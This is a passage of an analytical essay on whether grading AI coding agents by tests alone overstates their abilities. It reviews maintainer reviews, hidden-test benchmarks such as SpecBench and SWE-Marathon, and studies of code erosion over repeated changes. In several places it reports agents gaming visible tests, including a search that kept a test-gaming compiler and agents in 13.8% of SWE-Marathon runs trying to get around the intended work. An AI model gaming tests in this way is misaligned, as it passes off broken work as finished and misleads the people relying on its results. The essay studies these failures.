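The ratio is lowest for the AI model with the shortest measured horizon, as the accumulating-defect model with a fixed T predicts. But nearly all of the accumulating-defect model's advantage in the table comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has the fewest passing patches and a horizon rounded to two minutes. Both models' predictions are far off for GPT-5, whose ratio is three times that of Sonnet 4.5 even though its measured horizon is shorter. Differences in style or training between AI models can evidently matter more than task length.

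The ratios also depend on how strict the reviewers are. When the researchers describe fitting these curves to the merge decisions, they don't mention the 68% baseline. If reviewers accept only 68% of good work, the fair threshold for the maintainers' horizon is half of that, 34%, rather than 50%. With β = 1, that would raise Sonnet 4.5's horizon from eight minutes to about 15 and halve its ratio to about three.

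The researchers estimated that the doubling time was 9.8 months shorter when measured by tests than by maintainers' decisions, with a 95% interval from 158 months (about 13 years) shorter to two months longer. The interval includes zero, the difference expected under the constant-factor model. It also includes a difference of 13 years, which would mean that the horizon measured by maintainers' decisions had barely grown, as happens when T is fixed and the real horizon is near its limit. METR calls the interval too wide to take seriously.

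It is so lopsided because doubling times become very long when growth is slow. A horizon that grows from two minutes to eight over 15 months doubles every seven and a half months. If it grows only to two and a half minutes, the doubling time is nearly four years. With five models, a single odd result can account for much of that difference. A straight line fitted to the rounded figures on a logarithmic scale gives the maintainers' horizon a doubling time of about 14 months, or about eight months without GPT-5.

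The curves also don't show how q changes with task length. Dividing the maintainers' curve by the test curve gives a value of q for every length, but those values depend largely on the curves' assumed shape. Two logistic curves with the same slope and different horizons always give a q that falls as tasks get longer. For Sonnet 4.5, with β = 1, q would be 91% on one-minute tasks, 34% on half-hour tasks and 21% on two-hour tasks, even if maintainers had accepted the same share at every length.

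A direct test would count passing and accepted patches separately for each range of task lengths, but the published analysis gives only fitted curves. SWE-bench records task times in broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, so even those counts would cover only a few points on the scale of task length.

### Comparing the two reviews

Together, the two reviews seem to favour the accumulating-defect model. Reviewers accepted none of the passing solutions to the long tasks and 39% of those to the short ones (58% after adjustment). But the studies differed in more than task length, and METR warns that the results are not strictly comparable.

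| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | METR staff, who compared each solution with the human one | Maintainers, who didn't know who had written each patch |
| Projects | stdlib-js and hypothesis | scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Did the agent have to supply tests? | Yes | No |
| Human-patch baseline | None | 68% of 47 patches |
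| Passing solutions reviewed | 4 | 265 |

The rule about tests matters most. All four passing solutions in the 2025 review had too few tests, which was enough to reject them. The 2026 reviewers would not have counted this against them. The four would still have been rejected without the requirement, since every solution in the 2025 review had at least three of the five problems. But most of the remaining problems were with documentation and formatting, and how much of either a task needs depends on the kind of task as well as its length. Two of the three tasks that the 2025 report describes in detail add a new function to a library. A new function needs documentation and tests whether it takes 20 minutes or four hours to write, while a 17-line bug fix may need no new documentation.

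Chance could also explain the result. If reviewers accepted 39% of passing solutions at every length, they would still reject four in a row about 13% of the time. The comparison is some evidence that q falls on larger tasks, but a constant factor combined with a longer list of requirements would explain it just as well.

### Has acceptance improved at all?

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the 2026 data. It considered only the maintainers' acceptance rates and found no improvement since early 2025. If that is right, q fell over the period, because the number of passing patches rose from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

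The author tested the idea by fitting each pattern to four of the five models and predicting the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. A flat line had the smallest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a steady upward slope.

These differences are small. An error of 0.0100 corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points, and 0.0129 to one of about 11. With so few models, the test also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet is left out, the line is fitted to four models released within about seven months of each other and has to extrapolate back another eight months to predict the missing one. A flat line can therefore have the lower error even if acceptance is rising.

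Commenters also objected that the five models come from two companies and differ in size, so they don't form a single series. GPT-5 is the only OpenAI model, and without it the Anthropic models show an upward trend. Some also pointed out that all-or-nothing acceptance can hide progress. If a model goes from three serious mistakes in a patch to one, it has improved a lot, but the maintainer still rejects the patch. This fits the study's account of Opus 4, which moved many patches from failing the tests to needing only better code quality.

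The commenters' most practical complaint was that the data stop at Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Several had noticed a jump in quality in later Anthropic models. The author acknowledged these reports but replied that people had said the same throughout 2025, and that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for the newer models.

### Newer models and larger changes

That is still largely true. In late November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of smaller studies, included no later maintainer review. By then the models in the 2026 study were more than a year old, and test-only grading put the best new models' time horizon at around a work week.

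Repeating the study on the same benchmark would also be difficult. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. A remembered detail can help a model pass a test that requires something the task description left out, which raises the test score without improving the code. But a model that remembers the whole fix may submit code that a maintainer has already approved. Memory could therefore raise or lower q.

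The 2025 review took its tasks from a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes newer data that suggest more recent models speed developers up. However, it cautions that the trial method has become unreliable because some developers declined to take part or left some of their work out of the trial.

Maintainers' accounts are mixed. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library, and says that within a year AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes more difficulty at the database project Apache DataFusion, where open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. Lamb still sees a lot of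 AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom rather than its cause. Lamb thinks most of the new pull requests came from short prompts with little or no human checking, so they may show the models' worst work.

Records of real pull requests cover far more cases, but they don't measure q. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared 27,842 pull requests written by agents, whose use the contributors had not disclosed, with 199,343 written by people. Projects merged 87.4% of the agents' pull requests and 78.9% of the human ones, although the agents' were larger, with a median of 302 lines against 71. Within the same project, the agents' merge rate was four percentage points lower after adjusting for size and other differences. So the agents' higher overall rate came largely from which projects they worked on.

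Merge rates are hard to interpret even within one project. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand and found that the outcomes reflect both the agent's ability and the project's way of working. Some of the merged pull requests also included changes that a reviewer had made. A merge doesn't guarantee that the code is sound, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Maintainers miss defects too, so their acceptance rate may overstate real success.

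The closest thing to a maintainer review of 2026 models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote down what they would require before merging a solution to each of 150 tasks (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Automated tests and a language model then check each solution against those requirements, so no maintainer reads the individual patches. A solution scores zero if it breaks any requirement that a maintainer would insist on.

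In one task, the agent had to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output is the same either way, so an ordinary test of it would miss the defect. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination.

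In October 2026 Cognition released a version of FrontierCode with larger tasks. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Every model scored lower on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%, and the open model Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. The two strongest models kept more than 80% of their earlier scores, while Kimi K3 kept 40%.

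If the size of the tasks caused these drops, the stronger models handle longer tasks better, as we would expect if T rises as models improve. But the tasks in the new version also have 43% more mandatory requirements, which would lower the scores even at the same length. The scores also combine failures of basic function with failures of quality, so they don't show whether q itself fell.

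## Comparing visible tests with hidden tests as programs get larger

People read code slowly, so the two maintainer reviews covered changes of about 17 and about 500 lines. Automated tests can cover much larger programs. Researchers can give agents one set of tests, hold back a stricter set to stand in for the user, and compare results on the two sets for programs of any size.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares visible tests with hidden tests for 30 programs. Their reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

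### Two sets of tests for one program

In each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and a set of visible tests. It builds the program, running the visible tests and revising its code as it goes. Each visible test checks one feature, and the hidden tests combine these features, as real use would. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows, and filtering groups. A single query in a hidden test might join two tables, group the result by a column from one of them, and filter the groups.

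gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The reference programs pass both sets of tests, so the tests are consistent with each other. The specification also requires the features to work together, so an agent that followed it fully should have no gap between its visible and hidden test scores.

One agent wrote a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. The agent had written separate code for each operation, with no shared record of which columns existed. When a query joined two tables and then grouped the rows, the grouping code couldn't find the columns from the join.

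### How the gap changed with size

Agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests at every program size, so the gap between visible and hidden scores is roughly the share of hidden tests that the program fails. Percentage points are therefore less misleading here than usual, since the gap can't shrink just because few attempts pass.

Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the body of the paper they give 27 points, and that figure is for the 90th percentile of runs, the level that only the worst tenth exceed. The gap for a typical run could grow far less. The researchers found that the average gap also grows, but they give no separate slope for it, unless the 28 points in the abstract are meant to be that slope.

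The fit has an R² of 0.21, so program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. A 100-point gap means a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Each of these maximums comes from a single run, and some of the largest gaps came from programs that gamed the visible tests.

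The study's roughly 2,000 runs cover only 30 tasks, and runs of the same task share its peculiarities. The programming language also changes with program size. Seven of the nine smallest programs are in Python, while all of the largest are in C or Go. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), agents writing tests for existing projects handled Python well but struggled with C++, and the quality of their tests fell more steeply with project size than that of human-written tests.

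Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests but differed widely on the hidden ones. This is what we would expect if T, the human task time per disqualifying defect, rises as models improve. To tell whether T rises as fast as the measured horizon, we would need the gap for each model at each program size. Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model, still had gaps of 43 to 48 points when run in Anthropic's agent Claude Code, with all three search methods the researchers tried.

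A search method here repeatedly asks the agent for new versions of the program and selects which to develop further. Running the search for longer did not remove the gap, and among the worst runs it often grew. In one case the search dropped a partly working compiler in favour of a version that gamed the visible tests, because that version scored higher.

An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, found a similar effect on small programs for graphics chips. The gap between success on the visible measure and success in realistic use grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps of search to 57.8 points after 100. The tasks stayed the same, so working longer against a fixed set of tests can widen the gap even if the program doesn't get bigger. Long tasks usually give an agent more time to work against the tests.

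### Why interactions could outgrow the tests

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap's growth with program size to interactions between features, which increase faster than single-feature tests. Going from 10 features to 40 requires four times as many single-feature tests, but the number of pairs that might not work together rises from 45 (10 × 9 ÷ 2) to 780, or about 17 times as many.

Suppose that each interacting pair independently has a 1% chance of containing a defect that the tests miss. The next table shows the chance that the whole program has no such defect.

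| Features | Defect-free if every pair interacts | Defect-free if each feature interacts with four others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% (45 pairs) | 82% (20 pairs) |
| 40 | 0.04% (780 pairs) | 45% (80 pairs) |

If every feature interacts with every other, the number of defects grows roughly with the square of the number of features, and q falls much faster than exp(−t/T). If each feature interacts with only four others however large the program gets, the number of defects grows in proportion to size, as in the ordinary accumulating-defect model. Programmers divide software into modules partly to limit interactions, so defects in a well-organised program should grow more nearly in proportion to its size.

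The independence assumption is also doubtful. In the database example, one design mistake broke many combinations at once, and a good design would have made them all work. A large program may therefore have many defects of this kind or very few.

A larger program has more pairs that could be broken, so it is less likely to be free of defects, but this doesn't explain why the gap in SpecBench grows. The gap depends on the share of hidden tests that fail. If 1% of pairs were broken in both a small program and a large one, tests of randomly chosen pairs would fail 1% of the time in both. For the gap to grow, each hidden test has to become more likely to fail, which could happen because it runs through more code or because the visible tests have checked less of that code.

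The visible tests do check less of the larger programs, as the averages for each size group show.

| Size of reference program | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The programs get nine times larger while the number of visible tests hardly changes. Some of the growth in the gap may therefore come from having fewer tests for the amount of code, rather than from size itself. In a project whose tests grow along with its code, the gap might grow more slowly or not at all.

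When the researchers added visible tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to nine on a database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other programs. Agents evidently lacked the right tests in some cases, but in others they couldn't get the features to work together even with those tests.

A much larger compiler had a smaller gap. At 186,000 lines, it is longer than any of the reference programs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under continuous human supervision, and its development relied on a standard suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Agents working alone with one of the search methods had a median gap of 55 points on the same task.

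Half of the hidden tests came from the suite used to develop the compiler, which gave the compiler an advantage. But it also passed more than 97% of the tests that combine features in valid programs. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid code, which neither the visible tests nor the standard suite checked for. The gap on this task therefore measures untested kinds of behaviour as well as interactions between features.

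### From this gap to the acceptance rate

SpecBench is direct evidence that a program can pass its visible tests and still fail in use, and that this happens more often with large programs. However, the gap it measures between visible and hidden tests is quite different from the acceptance rate, q.

The most important difference is that SpecBench's agents could see the tests and revise their code until those tests passed. SWE-bench hides its tests from agents, so its scores are more comparable to SpecBench's hidden pass rate than to its visible one. The figure of 27 points per tenfold increase therefore can't be used to estimate how much test-only grading inflates a measured horizon. It is more relevant to a company that gives an agent tests and accepts its code once they all pass.

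Lines of code also measure program size rather than human task time. If a program with ten times as many lines takes a person 20 times as long to write, 27 points per tenfold increase in size becomes about 21 points per tenfold increase in time. The gap is an average over individual tests, whereas users accept or reject a whole program. A program that passes every visible test but fails 5% of the hidden ones has a gap of only five points, but users will reject it if those failures include losing data.

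The study uses passing the hidden tests as a proxy for real success, but maintainers might reject even programs that show no gap between visible and hidden test results. Functional tests miss many violations of reviewers' requirements, even on small repairs. *SWE-Gate* (2026) ran a second set of tests, written to reflect those requirements, on 644 patches that had passed the functional tests for an issue, and 221 of them (34%) failed.

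Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a "reward hacking gap", after the term for scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. Yet when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures were features that didn't work together or unhandled special cases. This distinction matters for a forecast because developers might reduce gaming with better training or stricter monitoring without making the models better at designing large programs.

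### What other long tasks add

The gap between visible and hidden tests persists in the newest models. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, 26 engineering tasks with time limits of four to 18 hours. It scored each solution on measures such as speed and accuracy, using the same formula for visible and hidden cases. On average, solutions scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases.

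The gap averaged 11 points where the hidden cases resembled the visible ones and 24 points where they differed by design. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases. In an experiment on two tasks, giving agents an extra hour and telling them to check every change did not improve their scores. Cole and colleagues suggest that the agents' checks resembled the cases they already had, so more checking mostly confirmed what they knew.

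In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, agents' own tests also only weakly predict hidden test results. In matched comparisons, 52.9% of stages passed the hidden tests when the agent's own final tests had passed, compared with 47.9% when the agent's tests had failed.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the longest tasks. Its 20 projects, which include writing a C compiler and a clone of the chat service Slack, would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Most come with some visible tests, and stricter hidden checks decide the result. No combination of model and agent software solved as many as 30% of the tasks. Agents tried to get around the intended work in 13.8% of runs, but none of these attempts earned credit.

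Desai and colleagues also had a language model examine 526 failures, and it found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of them. However, 31% of the failures were runs that ran out of time, and the main results don't separate programs that had passed the visible tests from those that had not, so we can't tell how many were finished programs with unseen defects. The results do show that agents usually fail very long tasks under strict grading, which is consistent with both models of the gap.

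*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a clear decline in success as tasks get larger. Its 115 tasks ask an agent to upgrade an open-source project to its next version, with a median change of about 3,700 lines. Claude's success rate fell from 48% on upgrades that change few files to 19% on those that change the most. But the agents saw none of the tests, so this is a decline in S_test rather than in q. Every task also had the same two-hour limit, which made the larger ones harder to finish.

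RoadmapBench offers a clue about whether errors are independent. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 69% of the parts of its upgrades, weighted by complexity, and 39% of whole upgrades. A typical upgrade has five parts. If the model had an independent 69% chance on each, it would finish only about 16% of upgrades (0.69⁵). The actual figure is more than twice that, so failures cluster in some upgrades. If undetected defects cluster in the same way, q will fall more slowly on long tasks than exp(−t/T).

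Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LongCLI-Bench*, come closer to measuring q. They used 20 tasks that take an expert about 17 hours on average, and ran separate tests for the new requirements and for functions that had worked before. Each of nine models made 60 attempts. From their success rates we can work out how often an agent met the new requirements without breaking anything else:

| Agents | Attempts that met the new requirements | Of these, broke nothing else |
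|---|---|---|
| Codex and Claude Code, six models | 61 | 48 (79%) |
| OpenHands, three open models | 22 | 11 (50%) |

A benchmark that tested only the new requirements would have counted all 83 attempts as solved. The stronger agents did less damage, again as we would expect if T rises with capability, though the two groups also used different agent software. The counts are small, and most of the successes probably came from the same few tasks. We also can't tell from them whether damage becomes more common on longer tasks. SWE-bench runs both kinds of test, so it would have caught this damage wherever its tests covered the affected functions.

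### When the tests are very thorough

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, suggests that better tests can nearly close the gap on large programs. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and example tests, and it can run the original program on any input to see the correct output. Each of the 25 programs has hundreds to thousands of tests. The agent never sees about a third of them, but it must pass all of them to solve the task.

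One of these programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of its 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command for handling dates. The task still counts as unsolved under the strict rule, but the gap is close to zero. SpecBench's medium-sized programs are about as large but average only 66 visible tests. If gotree has a typical share of hidden tests, the agents working on it saw around 1,300 tests, and they could generate as many more as they wanted by running the original program.

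The comparison has several weaknesses. The gotree figure comes from the best attempts, and the models may have seen gotree's source code in training. MirrorCode's hidden tests come from the same collection as its visible ones, whereas SpecBench's are deliberately different. Epoch AI estimates that gotree would take a person two to 17 weeks, a range so wide that lines of code are only a rough guide to human time. Most ordinary projects also have no finished program to copy.

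In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, under careful supervision, to rebuild ten standard Linux utilities from their manuals. They then tested both the new and the human-written versions with random input. The AI versions were typically as reliable as the human ones, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang. Random input is good at exposing crashes and endless loops, but it can't show that a feature is missing or that the code would be hard to maintain.

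## Following code quality as an agent extends its own code

A flaw that does no harm in a finished program, such as a duplicated rule, can cause problems when the program is extended. The studies in the last two sections mostly evaluated a program once, when the agent submitted it. A more direct test of whether defects accumulate is to have an agent keep extending its own code and see whether the later steps go worse.

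### One program, built in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At each problem's first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch to match a specification. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and its own code from the previous one. It has no record of its earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code what it did before.

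One problem asks for a command-line tool that searches source code:

1. Find exact text and simple text patterns in Python files.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Match patterns in the structure of the code.
4. Select matches by more complex rules, and fix them automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that builds Python into every part of its first version has a lot to rewrite at checkpoints 2 and 5. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code. It never sees the tests, which cover the new features and everything from earlier checkpoints.

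### Two measures of untidy code

The first measure, structural erosion, builds on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. A function that runs straight from top to bottom scores 1, and each decision point, such as an "if" or a loop, adds 1. The researchers give each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 20, and four functions of 25 lines with complexity 5. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones total 100, so erosion is 67%. If the agent splits the large function into four with a complexity of about 6 each, erosion falls to zero, though the program still has the same decision points. Erosion therefore measures how concentrated the branching is. Adding one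 "if" to a function of complexity 10 can also make erosion jump, because the function's whole mass then counts as eroded.

Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once, or duplicate the structure of other lines.

### What happened over the checkpoints

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The mean number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that increase would happen even in well-maintained code, because the programs were gaining features. But erosion is measured as a share, so it doesn't have to rise as a program grows.

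In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that had a complexity of 13 and used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. The function's complexity rose at every checkpoint, and by the eighth it had reached 92, with 240 lines of code. The agent had replaced the standard tool with its own loop, in which each of seven options had two nearly identical branches, one for each way of typing the option. It never wrote a shared helper for them.

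Pass rates also fell. No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Agents passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, at 64.6% of first checkpoints and 35.5% of last ones. The share of checkpoints at which they passed all the tests of new behaviour fell faster. The core pass rate was 2.5 times this share at the first checkpoint and 5.4 times at the last.

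These ratios are a rough stand-in for q, the acceptance rate among passing solutions. If the core tests are the test-only grade and the full set of new tests is the user's standard, users would accept 40% of passing solutions at the first checkpoint and 19% at the last. The accumulating-defect model predicts a fall like this. But the last checkpoints may also have trickier requirements, and the researchers didn't check for this by running them from clean code.

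### Does erosion cause the later failures?

SlopCodeBench shows that erosion and failure both increase as a program grows. It doesn't show that erosion causes the failures, and some of its results count against that. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018). The number of lines was a better predictor (−0.212). Erosion was correlated with higher costs at the next checkpoint (0.167), but program length was more strongly correlated with them (0.502). These results give little support to the claim in an earlier post about the project, *slop code bench*, that progress was constrained when erosion accumulated.

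An experiment with prompts comes closer to testing cause and effect. Orlanski and colleagues told three models to avoid wasteful patterns and oversized functions, which greatly reduced erosion:

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | All tests passed, plain prompt | All tests passed, quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
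| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

None of the pass rates rose, though reductions this large should have raised them if erosion were a major cause of failure. The prompt may have done harm that hid a benefit from lower erosion, for instance by drawing effort away from correctness. A second prompt, which told agents to plan first, also reduced erosion but lowered the share of checkpoints at which they passed every test.

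The prompts mostly improved the starting point. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4 with the first prompt ended with better code than it started with. Each checkpoint cost about 12% more on average.

### Agents working through real project histories

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to take a Python project from one release to the next by following its release notes. The 48 tasks change an average of 21 files each. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of these tasks.

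This drop shows that large changes are hard, but it is weak evidence about what accumulates as an agent extends its own code, because each task is a single change that starts from human code. Tests decide the result, so the drop is in S_test, the share of attempts that pass. The tasks that no agent solved combined 14.8 pull requests on average, compared with 1.7 for the easiest group. The agent software also made a big difference for some models. GLM-4.7 solved 39.6% of the tasks with SWE-agent and 4.2% with OpenHands.

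*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides parts of seven projects' histories into 98 milestones. Agents scored over 80% when they started each milestone from the human code, but at most 38% on the same milestones when they carried their own code forward. They kept adding new features at a steady rate while damage to existing functions accumulated.

The scoring penalizes this damage heavily. An average milestone has 17 tests for new features and 6,218 for existing ones. By the study's formula, an agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 40 of the existing ones (well under 1%) scores only 47%. One early mistake in widely used code could therefore account for much of the fall.

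*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 tasks, with up to 20 rounds of work on each. On average, a task covers 233 days of a project's history. In every round, one agent turns failing tests into a short list of requirements and another writes the code. Most models broke working code in more than three-quarters of the tasks, while two Claude Opus models avoided doing so in over half.

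For 12 of the 20 models, breakages became more frequent in later rounds. This is weak evidence of a trend, because 20 coin tosses give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time. The increase could also come from harder requirements, which are left for later rounds because agents deal with the easy ones first. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect on chains of related bug fixes, where performance fell by up to 70% as the chains got longer. Harder bugs late in the chain could also explain that fall.

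### The same task from two starting points

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the difficulty of later tasks from the effect of the inherited code. They took 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own. The task, model and hidden tests were the same both times. With five agent systems and two models, this gave 1,996 pairs of results.

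Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks when they started from their own code, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 7.2 points. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. It was larger still under a stricter standard, which also required every test from earlier tasks to pass:

| Condition of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
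|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The agent's code was a worse starting point than the developers' when it already failed tests, but just as good when it passed. Pan and colleagues then removed the few cases where the agent had already solved the next task, or where they couldn't check this. The remaining difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agent's code, with an interval from −0.5 to 6.1.

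In one case, an agent had to add a function that reads a patch from text. Its code lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. On the next task, the agent copied this faulty method from its own code and failed again. It solved that task when it started from the developers' code instead.

Inherited failures do accumulate, but most of them would not lower q, because a grader who ran the tests after each step would already have counted the first change as a failure. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding task. When such errors ruin the later stages of a long task, they lower S_test, and the measured horizon already reflects that.

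Some defects did pass the tests. In another project, the developers made the code work with Python 3 by defining two missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places its task involved. The agent's version passed the tests for that task and the next, but then the project gained new code that relied on those names, and eight of ten tests failed on the third task. Defects like this were either too rare to show up in the average or offset by cases where the agent's code helped.

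Three short changes may also be too few to show the effects of erosion. The median human fix was 17 lines, and the median project had about 1,700 lines of Python. Erosion might start to matter only after dozens of changes to a larger program.

### Can agents cope with untidy code?

*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) claims that technical debt, the future cost of shortcuts in code, directly lowers the quality of agents' work. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested this on six pairs of codebases. Both versions in each pair behave the same, but one has far more of the problems that the code checker SonarQube looks for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version.

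The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones. On clean code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both authors work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so they had no obvious interest in finding that clean code makes no difference to success. However, scores above 90% leave little room for improvement, and the agent was tested on single tasks rather than long sequences.

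Agents also cope with some outdated documentation. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents followed an outdated file path in 133 runs and found the right place in 130, mostly by searching the project. They finished their tasks without correcting the path, so the next agent would lose time too.

Together with the near-zero correlation in SlopCodeBench, these results suggest that untidy code makes agents' later work more expensive without making it fail much more often. How this affects T, the human task time per disqualifying defect, depends on who has to work with the code. If only agents read it, users have less reason to reject a tangled function that works, and T is longer than maintainers' reviews suggest. But if people have to approve and maintain the code, agents' ability to work with untidy code doesn't change T.

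Erosion and verbosity are also only proxies for what those people would reject. The widely used machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, about the agents' average, because its developers keep a separate implementation for each family of models. Maintainers in METR's study often rejected patches for poor code quality, so T may well fall as code erodes. But nobody has asked maintainers to review SlopCodeBench programs at successive checkpoints, so we can't convert a rise in erosion into a value of T.

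### Human code decays too

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same two measures to 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 past versions of each.

| | Agents | Human-maintained projects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

Human code therefore decays as well, but less often and about five times more slowly per step. But the steps aren't equivalent. A checkpoint adds a whole set of features to a small, new program, so each addition shifts the averages a lot. A human step changes a project that may be much larger and decades old. A fair comparison would have people work through the same 36 problems.

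If disqualifying defects built up in proportion to erosion, we could allow for human decay in the same way as the human-patch baseline allows for strict reviewers. Human work would produce one defect per 5T hours, and dividing the agents' acceptance rate by the human one gives

exp(−t/T) ÷ exp(−t/(5T)) = exp(−0.8t/T)

This is the same curve with T 25% longer. On these figures, human decay would account for only a fifth of the agents' defects.

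### Would a clean-up step reset the build-up?

An agent could also stop periodically to tidy its code. Trivedi and Schmitt created the clean versions of three projects this way. Agents fixed issues from SonarQube's list one by one, ran the tests after each module, and removed 72 to 88% of the issues. If they could remove the same share of disqualifying defects, T would become 3.6 to 8 times longer.

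But complexity per thousand lines fell by only 5 to 9%, since splitting a function mostly moves its complexity elsewhere, and the agents left some of the largest structures alone. The agents also had a list of each issue's location. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) describes earlier research in which models without concrete goals fell back on their own idea of clean code.

Agents did much worse at repairing faults that nobody had pointed out. In the study by Pan and colleagues, agents passed every test 1.9% of the time when they started from their own faulty code, compared with 23.7% when they started the same tasks from the developers' code. That suggests they repaired roughly one in 12 of the faulty codebases they inherited. Catching one defect in 12 would make T only 9% longer. These agents weren't told to look for old faults and couldn't see the tests that would have exposed them,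 so a dedicated review might do better.

### Whether newer models do better

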